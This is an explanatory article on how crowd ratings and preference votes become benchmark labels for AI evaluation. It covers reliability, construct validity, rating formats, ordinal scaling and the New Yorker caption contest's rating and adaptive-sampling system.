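# Crowd Ratings as Ground Truth for AI Evaluation: How Human Preferences Become Benchmark Labels and What Those Labels Measure

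## What it means to treat people's ratings as the right answer

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers call the answers that count as correct the ground truth. The ground truth for a sum is a number. There is no answer to look up for which of two jokes is funnier, so the benchmark's builders ask people to judge, or find a record of what people liked. They combine many judgements into one verdict for each item or pair of items, called a preference label, and treat that label as the correct answer when they score models.

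Benchmarks of this kind cover jokes, short stories, chatbot answers, advertising and office work. For instance, *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) builds one from The New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest, which has both readers' ratings and editors' choices. Whether a high score means a model is funny, helpful or good at writing depends on what the labels measure.

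### Questions with and without an answer key

Mathematics benchmarks contrast most clearly with crowd ratings because they can grade answers without relying on anyone's opinion. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred expert-level problems whose answers are all integers or symbolic expressions, so a program can grade them, as *First Proof* (2026) notes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, translated into the formal proof language Lean. A problem counts as solved exactly when a checking program accepts the submitted proof. People still choose the problems, and they can include only conjectures that can be stated using Lean's library of definitions.

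In software, tests can settle whether code does certain things, but maintainers have to judge whether it is good code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source projects, runs tests on the code that a model writes. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) took AI-written patches that had passed those tests and asked four maintainers of the projects whether they would merge them. The maintainers' decisions were noisy, and they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their own projects had merged. After adjusting for this noise, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI-written patches, some because they did not fix the fault and others because the code was badly written.

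The distinction therefore applies to individual questions rather than whole subjects. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers users of a mathematics forum would accept. Automatic correctness checks barely helped, scoring at most 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Criteria stated in words, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, scored about 0.65.

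Most published benchmarks have an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, 13.0% used human ratings, and only 1.8% used human ratings alone. Those counts probably understate the role of human preference, because another 17.1% used a language model as judge, often as a cheap substitute for people. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does without a key because a definitive ground truth is hard to establish for many complex tasks and sometimes unattainable. The paper treats "ground truth" and "human preference" as opposite kinds of benchmark. In practice, the distinction fades once somebody scores a model against a file of preference labels, because the labels then determine the score just as an answer key would.

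### From an item to a label

Getting from a joke or story to its label takes five steps, each involving a choice. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of short fiction, is a good example because it documents the choices made.

1. Somebody picks the items. Fein and colleagues took stories that users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts had written in reply to a shared prompt. They dropped any story with fewer than ten upvotes, under 50 words, or over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which language models count text).
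2. Somebody picks the raters, or accepts whoever turns up. Here the raters were the forum's own readers, self-selected and anonymous.
3. The raters answer a question. An upvote button has no wording, so a vote may mean "well written", "made me laugh" or "more people should see this". Where researchers do write the question, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, urge them to decide whether they want each rater's own view or the application of one stated rule.
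4. Somebody combines the answers. Reddit's count of votes did this for LitBench. Other benchmarks take a mean or a majority, or fit a statistical model.
5. Somebody turns the combined figure into a label. Fein and colleagues paired stories on the same prompt and recorded the one with more upvotes as preferred, but only where the gap was at least 25% and the winner had appeared later than the loser, since an older story has had longer to collect votes.

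After these steps, readers still preferred the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. Readers may like long stories, or better writers may write more, and we can't tell which from the votes. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one, which left 2,480 pairs for the test.

Their filtering choices changed the result. They trained small models on less carefully filtered pairs and ran them on the finished test. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length correction, and the model trained without the length correction usually picked the longer story. The comparison is slightly circular because the test pairs had been through the same filters as the best training set, but it still shows that two reasonable people could start from the same votes and produce different answer keys.

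### Two uses of the labels

LitBench tests whether a model can predict which of two stories readers preferred. The model's score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the label. In the 2025 study, the best general-purpose model reached 73%, and the best reward models (models trained on preference labels to predict which output people will prefer) reached 78%. Because the labels already exist, anyone can test a new model without recruiting raters. A perfect score is not the obvious target, but one person's accuracy is not an upper limit for a model either, as Hessel and colleagues point out about captions, because the labels come from more than one person and tastes vary.

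The other use has people judge the model's own output. On Chatbot Arena, a public website built by Chiang and colleagues, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the votes feed a leaderboard. The judges can also be experts instead of a crowd. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in each occupation compare a model's document, spreadsheet or slide deck with one by a human professional, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the best model at the time won or tied in 47.6% of them.

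There is no stored answer key here, so every new model needs new votes. The score also depends on the competing outputs and on the judges' standards when they voted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that Arena voters' standards have been rising.

The two uses measure different abilities. A good judge of stories may write dull ones, so a LitBench score is weak evidence of how well a model writes. But the same judgements can serve both purposes. Patwardhan and colleagues used expert comparisons to score models, then reused them as the answer key for testing an automatic grader. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which is best compared with the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another.

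### Judgements people were asked for and judgements they left behind

Judgements can be *elicited*, as when researchers asked GDPval's experts for their verdicts, or *found*, as when Fein and colleagues collected votes that Reddit's readers had already cast for their own reasons. Spangher and colleagues assembled what is probably the largest collection of found judgements to date, with 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. They sort the judgements by how they were made. Gatekeepers, such as journals and software projects, accept or reject each submission. Expert curators, such as prize juries, pick a few winners from a large pool. Communities vote, cite or follow.

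Found judgements, such as upvotes, are plentiful, and the people who made them had at least an interest in the matter. But the researcher doesn't control how they were made. Voters did not all see the same items, and a post's vote count depends on lucky timing as well as quality. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalyses an experiment in which people chose directly between pairs of images from Reddit. It finds that the images' net upvotes carried less information about those choices than a poll of three people would, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

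Gatekeepers' decisions are also noisy. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the 882 papers analysed. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A benchmark that uses "accepted at NeurIPS" as its label for a good paper inherits this noise.

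Asking people directly lets the researcher control the comparison by showing everyone the same pair, shuffling the order and adding a question to catch inattentive raters. But it also produces answers from people who had no opinion until someone asked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart replied almost at random. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of this large effect may come from a change in whose views were counted, and not only from the reduction in noise.

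### Reliability and construct validity

Social scientists call the quality a test is meant to measure a *construct*. Funniness, helpfulness and writing quality are constructs. Researchers can't observe them directly, so they infer them from something observable, such as votes. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set out two standards for judging this inference. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the scores reflect the construct and not something else.

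Their simplest example is height. If a ruler's errors are as often too high as too low, the average of many readings approaches the person's true height. But both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, so averaging more of those reports gives a more precise figure that is still too high.

A crowd's ratings can also be consistent without being accurate. Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure how accurate chatbot answers are. It has 100 pairs of answers to medical questions, and 1,000 raters mark the more accurate answer in each pair. The raters are not doctors and have no time to check the facts, so they go by which answer looks more thorough. In every pair, about 980 of them choose the longer one. If the raters are split into two groups of 500, both groups produce the same 100 labels, and so do another 1,000 raters a month later, so the labels are almost perfectly reliable.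 Then a doctor checks the facts and finds that the longer answer was more accurate in only 50 of the 100 pairs. The labels identify the more accurate answer no more often than a coin toss would, and the surest way for a chatbot to score well is to give longer answers.

One can write a rater's impression of an answer as

impression = *c* × accuracy + *b* × length + error.

Averaging over *n* independent raters divides the variance of the error term by *n* but leaves *b* × length unchanged, because all the raters share it. In the example *c* is nearly zero, so the average converges on length. Spangher and colleagues use the term "spurious feature" for a property that, like length here, predicts the labels without capturing the construct.

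Real crowd data can be about as repeatable as invented data. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much people like advertisements placed in chatbot answers, reports that random halves of its judgements agreed with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in its two conditions. This is good evidence that the ratings are stable, but it doesn't show what they measure. Low reliability also limits validity, because labels that change from one run to the next cannot track anything closely.

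A doctor could settle the medical example, but no expert can settle how funny something is. Psychologists had long faced the same difficulty in measuring personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the concept of construct validity to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Researchers can collect indirect evidence by checking whether the scores agree with other measures of the same construct, whether they vary with things they should not (length, posting time), and whether they predict what the construct ought to predict. Jacobs and Wallach stress that the outcome is always a matter of degree. Many benchmark makers do not address the question; Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

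### Two readings of disagreement

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer caption A and 40 prefer caption B. One reading is that A is funnier and 40 people got it wrong. They were tired, missed the reference or pressed the wrong button. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this down much as one would for the ruler:

label = truth about the item + error,

where the error may come from a hard item, a rater's steady habits or a passing lapse. On this reading more raters bring the label closer to the truth, and a model that answers B is mistaken.

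On the other reading nobody got it wrong. Sixty people find A funnier, forty find B funnier, and each of them would say the same tomorrow. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that genuine variation of this sort is common and that the usual practice of minimising it assumes a single truth that may not exist. Chew and colleagues add a term for it:

label = shared truth about the item + this rater's own view of it + error.

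The label "A is better" records what most people in one particular group prefer. More raters from that group will measure the majority preference more precisely, but the majority in another group might prefer B. A model that answers B has given the answer preferred by a minority of the first group.

A 60–40 split looks the same on both readings. Telling them apart requires repeated judgements by the same people, and even those can mislead. Chew and colleagues studied 500 items for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and, two months later, had reviewed the labels, including their own. When the study counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the model). When it counted a departure as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own label,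 the variation between items almost vanished (0.05) and the variation between annotators was large (1.19). Four annotators are too few to support firm conclusions from the last figure. Still, whether the same annotations seem to reflect difficult items or inconsistent people depends on which definition of truth is used.

Some disagreement fits neither reading well. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who score answers for helpfulness, where one takes the word to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be careful and repeat their scores exactly, but they are measuring different constructs. Chew and colleagues expect most real tasks to involve a mixture of kinds of disagreement. Telling them apart requires knowing who gave each judgement and whether they would give it again, and a count of upvotes doesn't show either.

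## What raters are asked and the scale they answer on

The New Yorker's caption contest has asked readers to judge captions in two ways. In some votes, a reader saw one caption and answered "How funny is this caption?" with unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, which the website stored as 1, 2 or 3. In others, a reader saw two captions and chose the funnier. *NEXT data*, the public archive of these votes, contains both kinds. A comparison can record a slight preference between two captions that a reader finds somewhat funny, but only ratings can show that a reader dislikes both.

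### What each format records

Suppose a reader finds caption A hilarious, B quite funny, C slightly less funny than B, and D not funny at all. That reader might answer as follows in five common formats.

| Format | The reader's answers | What the answers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Three categories | A funny; B and C somewhat funny; D unfunny | That B is funnier than C |
| Five or seven points | A 5, B 4, C 3, D 1 | How large the step between two points is |
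| Slider from 0 to 100 | A 93, B 61, C 55, D 8 | Whether the reader would put B at 61 again tomorrow |
| Pairwise choice | A over B, B over C, and so on for six pairs | How much funnier A is, and whether any caption is funny |
| Best-worst scaling | A best, D worst | The order of B and C, and whether any caption is funny |

Five-point scales are the most common in studies of computer-generated text, according to *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021). Extra points help only if raters can use them consistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) warn in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that a fine-grained scale can overwhelm people and make their answers less consistent. A slider is the extreme case, because it records a difference between 61 and 62 even if the rater noticed none. Language models used as judges (LLM judges)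 may not gain from extra points either. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), one grading method scored 0.263 on a set of health questions with a five-point scale and 0.254 with a seven-point scale, a difference too small to favour either scale.

Raters who choose between two items don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but comparing every pair takes many more questions. Four captions make six pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500, so researchers usually ask about a fraction of the pairs and fit a statistical model to the raters' choices. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) points out that these choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It also finds that comparing responses side by side can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style.

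Best-worst scaling gets more out of each question. Choosing A as best and D as worst settles five of the six pairs, as *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) spells out, and leaves only B against C open. Each item appears in several different sets of four, and its score is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown,

which runs from −1 to 1. The two choices may not be equally easy. When people sorted passages from historical biodiversity surveys for *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), they agreed more often about the worst passage in a set than about the best, though this probably reflects the particular texts.

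A rater comparing four items must pick a best one, even if all four are bad, so the resulting scores are relative. They can be mistaken for direct ratings when researchers convert them to a rating scale. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of how heavily chatbots praise their users, collected 718 best-worst judgements of sentences containing praise and rescaled the scores to run from 1 to 7. A sentence near 7 is one that raters repeatedly picked as the most intense in its set. No rater gave it a 7, and it would have scored lower among more intense sentences.

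### Ordinal categories and interval arithmetic

A scale is *ordinal* if its categories have an order but no known distances between them. It is *interval* if equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, as with degrees Celsius. Rating scales are ordinal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give the example of a survey respondent for whom "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" are close together, while "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree" are far apart. Averaging answers numbered 1 to 4 treats these distances as equal.

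The spacing assumed between categories can decide which of two captions wins. Suppose "unfunny", "somewhat funny" and "funny" are scored 1, 2 and 3. If 100 people all rate a mild caption "somewhat funny", its mean is 2.00. If another 100 people rate a divisive caption, with 55 choosing "unfunny" and 45 choosing "funny", its mean is 1.90, so the mild caption is ahead. Now suppose the step from "somewhat funny" to "funny" is really twice as large as the step below it, so that the categories are worth 0, 1 and 3. The same ratings then put the divisive caption ahead, with a mean of 1.35 against 1.00.

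Means can also mislead when people differ in how widely their reactions vary. The usual way to show this is an *ordered-probit model*, which assumes that each rater has a reaction somewhere on a continuous line and that thresholds cut the line into categories. If reactions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of raters who choose category *k* is

P(*k*) = Φ((τ*ₖ* − μ)/σ) − Φ((τ*ₖ*₋₁ − μ)/σ),

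where τ*ₖ* is the threshold at the top of category *k*, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in Bürkner and Vuorre's worked case, 68% of raters land in the category between the thresholds.

With the same thresholds on the contest's three-category scale, a mild caption with a mean reaction of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1 would be rated unfunny by 2% of people, somewhat funny by 48% and funny by 50%, for a mean rating of 2.48. A divisive caption with a higher mean reaction of 1.2 but a standard deviation of 3 would be rated unfunny by 23%, somewhat funny by 24% and funny by 53%, for a mean rating of only 2.29. The divisive caption scores lower because the many people who find it hilarious can answer nothing stronger than "funny".

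Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call this an inversion. They also demonstrate false alarms, where two groups have the same underlying mean but different average ratings, and misses, where the underlying means differ but the average ratings match. Averaging several rating questions together does not fix these errors. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales (the usual name for agree–disagree and similar rating scales), and every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as plain numbers.

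It is harder to know how often treating ordinal ratings as metric changes a result. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) analyses star ratings of 30 films with both ordinal and metric models and gets noticeably different rankings. One pair of films swaps places, but the post selects that pair to illustrate the problem. Howcroft and Rieser tested how often each method detects a real difference between two text-generating systems. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings, used them to simulate new experiments, and found that an ordinal analysis of 50 items was about as sensitive as a metric analysis of 100. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favoured the ordinal analysis.

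When Kiritchenko and Mohammad summarised ratings of how positive or negative words are, the mean gave better results than the median or the most common answer. The ordered-probit model makes its own assumption, that the underlying opinions follow a bell curve. Means are probably good enough to separate a caption most people like from one most people don't, but they are much weaker evidence when two captions score almost the same or when one divides its readers.

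### How the other items change a rating

Raters also judge an item against whatever else they have seen. Some of the clearest measurements of this effect come from tests of synthetic speech, which usually report the *mean opinion score*, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an old test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 speech systems together. They had new listeners rate only the better half of the systems, then did the same with the best 46, 23 and 11. The recordings were unchanged, so the scores should have stayed about the same if listeners judged each recording on an absolute standard.

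In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems received a 1, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. One system's score fell by 1.28 points, almost a third of the distance from 1 to 5, and the largest falls in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11. Some decline was expected on a retest because the systems were chosen for their high scores, but each had 304 ratings, so luck can explain only a small part of a fall that size. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute it to *range-equalising bias*, the tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the items. The bias was only partial, since ratings in the new tests still leaned towards the top of the scale and the best systems' scores barely changed.

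Testing systems within a narrow range of quality also has an advantage. Among the 55 possible pairs of the top 11 systems, the original test found two statistically significant differences, while the test of those 11 systems alone found 25. In the original test, poor systems had taken up the lower part of the scale, which left the good ones with similar scores. A benchmark that mixes terrible and excellent outputs may therefore be bad at ranking the excellent ones.

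The same bias makes scores from different years hard to compare. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022. It was rated alongside better systems each time, but the tests also differed in listeners, sentences and training data, so the bias may not explain the whole decline.

To keep the scale consistent, researchers include *anchors*, fixed examples of good and bad quality, in every test, but anchors don't fully work. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier listening experiment in which scores changed when the other recordings did, even though the anchors stayed the same. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave their raters example words for both ends and the middle of a nine-point scale. When the same person rated the same term again, minutes or days later, the answer changed 37% of the time, by an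 average of 1.27 points.

### Do comparisons give better labels than ratings?

If raters keep shifting their standards, it may help to ask them only for comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested this on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Twenty people rated how positive or negative each term was. The researchers then collected the same total number of answers using best-worst scaling, in which raters see four terms at a time and pick the most positive and the most negative. When they split each method's answers randomly in half and ranked the terms from each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many answers.

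The gap was largest for the hardest items. For positive phrases built from a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation between halves was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. But the experiment counted one judgement about four terms as equal to one rating of one term, which probably makes best-worst scaling look more efficient than it is. It also tested only reliability, not validity, and the two methods' scores for those negated phrases were almost uncorrelated.

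Rating chatbot answers and comparing them directly can also produce different preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate single answers from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of answers or call them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. These preferences differed from the direct choices for 58% of 500 pairs.

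That figure overstates the conflict because it counts a verdict of "equal" and a narrow win as a complete disagreement. People also disagree within a single format. In the direct comparisons, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called the pair equal. Still, the format seems to have changed what people were judging. Bansal and colleagues found that raters favoured denser answers when scoring them one at a time and more accurate answers when comparing them.

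The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each generated several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. One reward model was trained on ratings and the other on pairwise comparisons. When people judged by comparison, the system using the comparison-trained reward model beat the original language model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system using the ratings-trained one beat it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the margins were nearly equal, at 4 and 5 points respectively.

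One compromise is to show people two items side by side and have them rate each one. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) did this for chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, using a scale from 1 to 5 and allowing equal scores. The format captures both how good each answer is and how much the two differ. Agreement among raters was high (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though detailed criteria and screening of raters may explain that just as well as the format does.

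LLM judges also agreed with human raters much more often when they scored answers in pairs. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict of win, loss or tie on 41.7% of pairs when it scored the answers one at a time, and on 59.2% when it scored them together. Some of that gain may be because the raters had also seen the answers in pairs.

### Wording, order and ties

The words attached to a scale can matter more than its length. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tests how stable language models' stated preferences are, uses three scales for rating a job applicant's cover letter. The number 3 means "likely" on the four-point scale, "neutral" on the five-point scale and "unlikely" on the six-point scale. Pooling the numbers without their labels would therefore treat "likely" and "unlikely" as the same answer.

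Researchers can also use instructions to tell raters what to expect. Cooper and Yamagishi told listeners in the question itself that every voice was computer-generated, although five of the top 11 "systems" were recordings of real people. Clearer instructions can reduce noise. Howcroft and Rieser describe a set of texts that new raters judged again with fuller definitions and guidance, and these raters agreed with one another more than the original raters had. Researchers can ask separately about qualities such as accuracy and tone, but the answers often mostly reflect one overall impression.

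In a pairwise test, some raters may favour whichever item is on the left. The usual remedy is to shuffle the positions, which stops either item from benefiting but doesn't remove the noise. Suppose 10% of raters always choose the left-hand caption, and 70% of the rest prefer caption A. With shuffling, A wins 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% of the votes. When Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge, they instead asked about each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if the answer flipped. Such an "equal" shows that the judge was sensitive to position, and the two answers may still differ in quality.

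Researchers can handle ties in several defensible ways, which can produce very different results. Suppose 30 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 have no preference.

- If the researchers discard the ties, A wins 60% of the remaining votes.
- If they give half of each tie to each side, A wins 55%.
- If they report how often A "won or tied", as GDPval does, A gets 80%.
- If they force everyone to choose, the result depends on how the undecided 50 make up their minds. Should all of them pick the longer caption, and B is longer, B wins 70%.

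All of these rules are used in some form. A prompt in *Judging the Judges* requires the LLM judge to pick a winner even when two answers are similar. Bansal and colleagues removed the "equal" pairs before training their reward model on comparisons, because its training method cannot learn from them. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) derives its pairwise results from 1-to-5 ratings and records a tie whenever two ratings are equal, so the number of ties depends partly on how coarse the scale is. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that two response options worked best overall for LLM judges that compare pairs, although some well-known evaluations offer five.

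### Two funniness scores that cannot be compared

Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, present an AI system that writes captions for New Yorker cartoons. People rated its captions from 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny"). The paper's appendix gives a mean of 3.51 from 12 raters, while its main results give 3.54 from 20 raters; the difference is too small to matter here. In the magazine's own contest, the captions that readers put in the top ten average 1.824 on the scale from 1 to 3. It is tempting to convert both figures to a share of the available range:

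AI captions: (3.51 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.63

Readers' top ten: (1.824 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.41

The AI captions seem to be well ahead of the best human ones, but the conversion only gives the two scales the same endpoints, so the same answer can still get different scores. "Funny" is the top answer in the contest and converts to 1.00, while in the paper it is the second-highest answer and converts to 0.75.

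Suppose 100 people read a caption: 30 don't find it funny, 40 are mildly amused and 30 find it funny. On the contest's scale the mean is 2.0, which is 0.50 of the way up the scale. On the paper's scale, the 40 might divide equally between "slightly funny" and "moderately funny", and the last 30 might divide into 20 for "funny" and 10 for "very funny". The mean would then be 2.6, which is only 0.40 of the way up, even though people's reactions are the same. In this example the paper's wording lowers the AI captions' scores, so correcting for it would widen their lead.

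Other differences could easily have the opposite effect. Shang and colleagues' raters saw seven captions for each cartoon, all written by AI systems, and the weakest system averaged 2.47. A caption may have earned a 4 for being the best of the seven. Contest readers were choosing among human entries, which number about 6,000 per cartoon in one of the datasets the paper uses. In Cooper and Yamagishi's experiment, changing which other systems were rated alongside it moved one system's score by 0.32 of the range, more than the gap of 0.22 between the two caption scores. Nobody has measured the size or direction of this effect on the caption scores.

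The dozen or so recruited raters may also have been more generous than the contest's voters. Unlike the voters, they first had to decide whether a caption was relevant to the cartoon, and an irrelevant caption automatically scored 1.

The paper's ratings are better evidence about its own seven systems, because the same people rated all of them on the same cartoons. The new system averaged 3.54 and the runner-up 3.16. To find out whether the new system's captions are funnier than the readers' favourites, researchers would need to mix the two sets, hide who wrote each caption and ask the same people the same question about all of them. Shang and colleagues compared AI captions with human ones, but used GPT-5 as the judge. On pairs of human captions from the contest, GPT-5 had picked the higher-ranked one 73.5% of the time.

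## From many ratings of one item to a mean score

Each week The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Radev, Stent and colleagues describe an earlier form of the contest in *Humor in Collective Discourse*. More than 5,000 readers sent in captions, the editors picked three, and readers voted for the funniest. Readers now rate thousands of captions on a website before the editors choose, and the website ranks every entry by its ratings. The Pudding, an online magazine of visual essays, reports that The New Yorker's editors receive the ranking and, as far as it knows, use it to choose the finalists.

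### How the contest collects its ratings

Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, gathered eight years of these ratings into one dataset. A contest runs as follows.

1. Readers submit captions, and staff filter the entries.
2. A visitor to the website sees the cartoon with one caption and rates it from 1 (unfunny) to 3 (funny). The cartoon then stays on the screen and another caption appears.
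3. An algorithm uses the ratings received so far to decide which caption to show next, a method called adaptive sampling. Promising captions appear more often.
4. The website averages each caption's ratings, and the averages give the ranking.

| Zhang and colleagues' dataset | |
|---|---|
| Contests | 365 |
| Captions per contest | about 6,044 |
| Ratings in total | 284 million |
| Mean score of all captions | 1.214 |
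| Mean score of each contest's top ten | 1.824 |
| Ratings per caption, top 5% | about 821 |
| Ratings per caption, bottom half | about 85 |

These figures work out to about 778,000 ratings in an average contest. Roughly a third go to the 300 or so captions in the top 5%, and another third to the 3,000 in the bottom half. That leaves about 100 ratings for each caption in between, so the algorithm collects extra ratings only for captions near the top. According to conference slides by Zhang and colleagues, the leading captions get 1,000 to 5,000 ratings each.

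A few contests departed from this routine. According to NextML's *Crowdsourcing interface*, the documentation for the voting site, some visitors in contest 560 also rated how *original* a caption was. The columns in the file of those ratings are still labelled "unfunny", "somewhat funny" and "funny", so a researcher who averaged every file in the archive without reading the notes would count originality ratings as humour ratings.

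### The mean and its standard error

If a caption has *n* ratings *r*₁ to *rₙ*, its mean is

*m* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*) / *n*.

The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings spread around that mean:

*s* = √( Σ(*rᵢ* − *m*)² / *n* ).

The standard error estimates how far the mean itself would typically move if a fresh set of *n* readers rated the same caption:

SE = *s* / √*n*.

More ratings reduce the standard error, and halving it takes four times as many ratings. They do not reduce *s*, because readers still disagree.

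On a scale of 1, 2 and 3 the mean also has a simple meaning:

*m* = 1 + (share of ratings that are at least "somewhat funny") + (share that are "funny").

For the average caption, the two shares add up to 0.214, so at least 79% of its ratings must be "unfunny", however the rest are split between the other two answers. Even the top ten average 1.824, which is below "somewhat funny".

Two captions can have the same mean but different distributions of ratings. Suppose 20% of readers rate a mild caption unfunny and 80% rate it somewhat funny, while 60% rate a divisive caption unfunny and 40% rate it funny. Both captions have a mean of 1.8.

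| | Mean | Standard deviation | SE at 85 ratings | SE at 821 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild caption | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Divisive caption | 1.80 | 0.98 | 0.106 | 0.034 |

A range of two standard errors on either side of the mean contains the true value about 95% of the time. With 85 ratings, that range runs from 1.71 to 1.89 for the mild caption and from 1.59 to 2.01 for the divisive one. The divisive caption would need about six times as many ratings to reach the same precision as the mild one.

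Collecting more ratings won't break the tie, since both means settle at 1.80, but changing the spacing of the categories can break it in either direction. If "funny" counts as 4, the divisive caption leads by 2.2 to 1.8. If "somewhat funny" counts as 2.5 instead, the mild caption leads by the same margin. The standard error measures only the variation from which readers happened to give ratings, not the effect of how the categories are spaced.

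It may not measure even that luck exactly. The formula assumes that ratings are independent and that the number of ratings does not depend on their values. *NEXT data* explains that the website gives a returning visitor a new participant number, so an enthusiast who comes back every day appears in the data as several people. The algorithm also makes the number of ratings depend on the ratings themselves.

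### How the algorithm chooses the next caption

Showing all 6,044 captions equally often would use most of the readers' time on captions with no chance of winning, but showing only the current leader could miss a better caption whose early ratings happened to be low. Statisticians study this trade-off as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

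The contest's earlier rounds used a method called lil' UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. It gives each caption the benefit of the doubt in proportion to how little is known about it:

1. Show every caption once, since a caption with no ratings has no mean.
2. For each caption, compute the mean of its ratings so far.
3. Add a bonus that is large for a caption with few ratings and shrinks as ratings arrive.
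4. Show the caption with the highest total, record the new rating, and return to step 2.

The bonus has roughly the form

bonus = *c* × √( log(log(*n*)/δ) / *n* ),

where *c* is a constant and δ sets how cautious the method is. The logarithms change very slowly, so the bonus falls almost in step with 1/√*n*, just as the standard error does.

A simplified bonus of 2/√*n* is enough to show how this works.

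| Caption | Ratings | Mean | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| B | 25 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| C | 100 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

The next visitor sees B, although A has the higher mean, because B might still be better. If B's mean stays at 1.50, its total drops just below 1.80 after 20 more ratings, and the next visitor sees A. C will not appear again unless the totals of both A and B fall below 1.30. Without new ratings, C's mean stays at 1.10 even if its first 100 readers were not typical.

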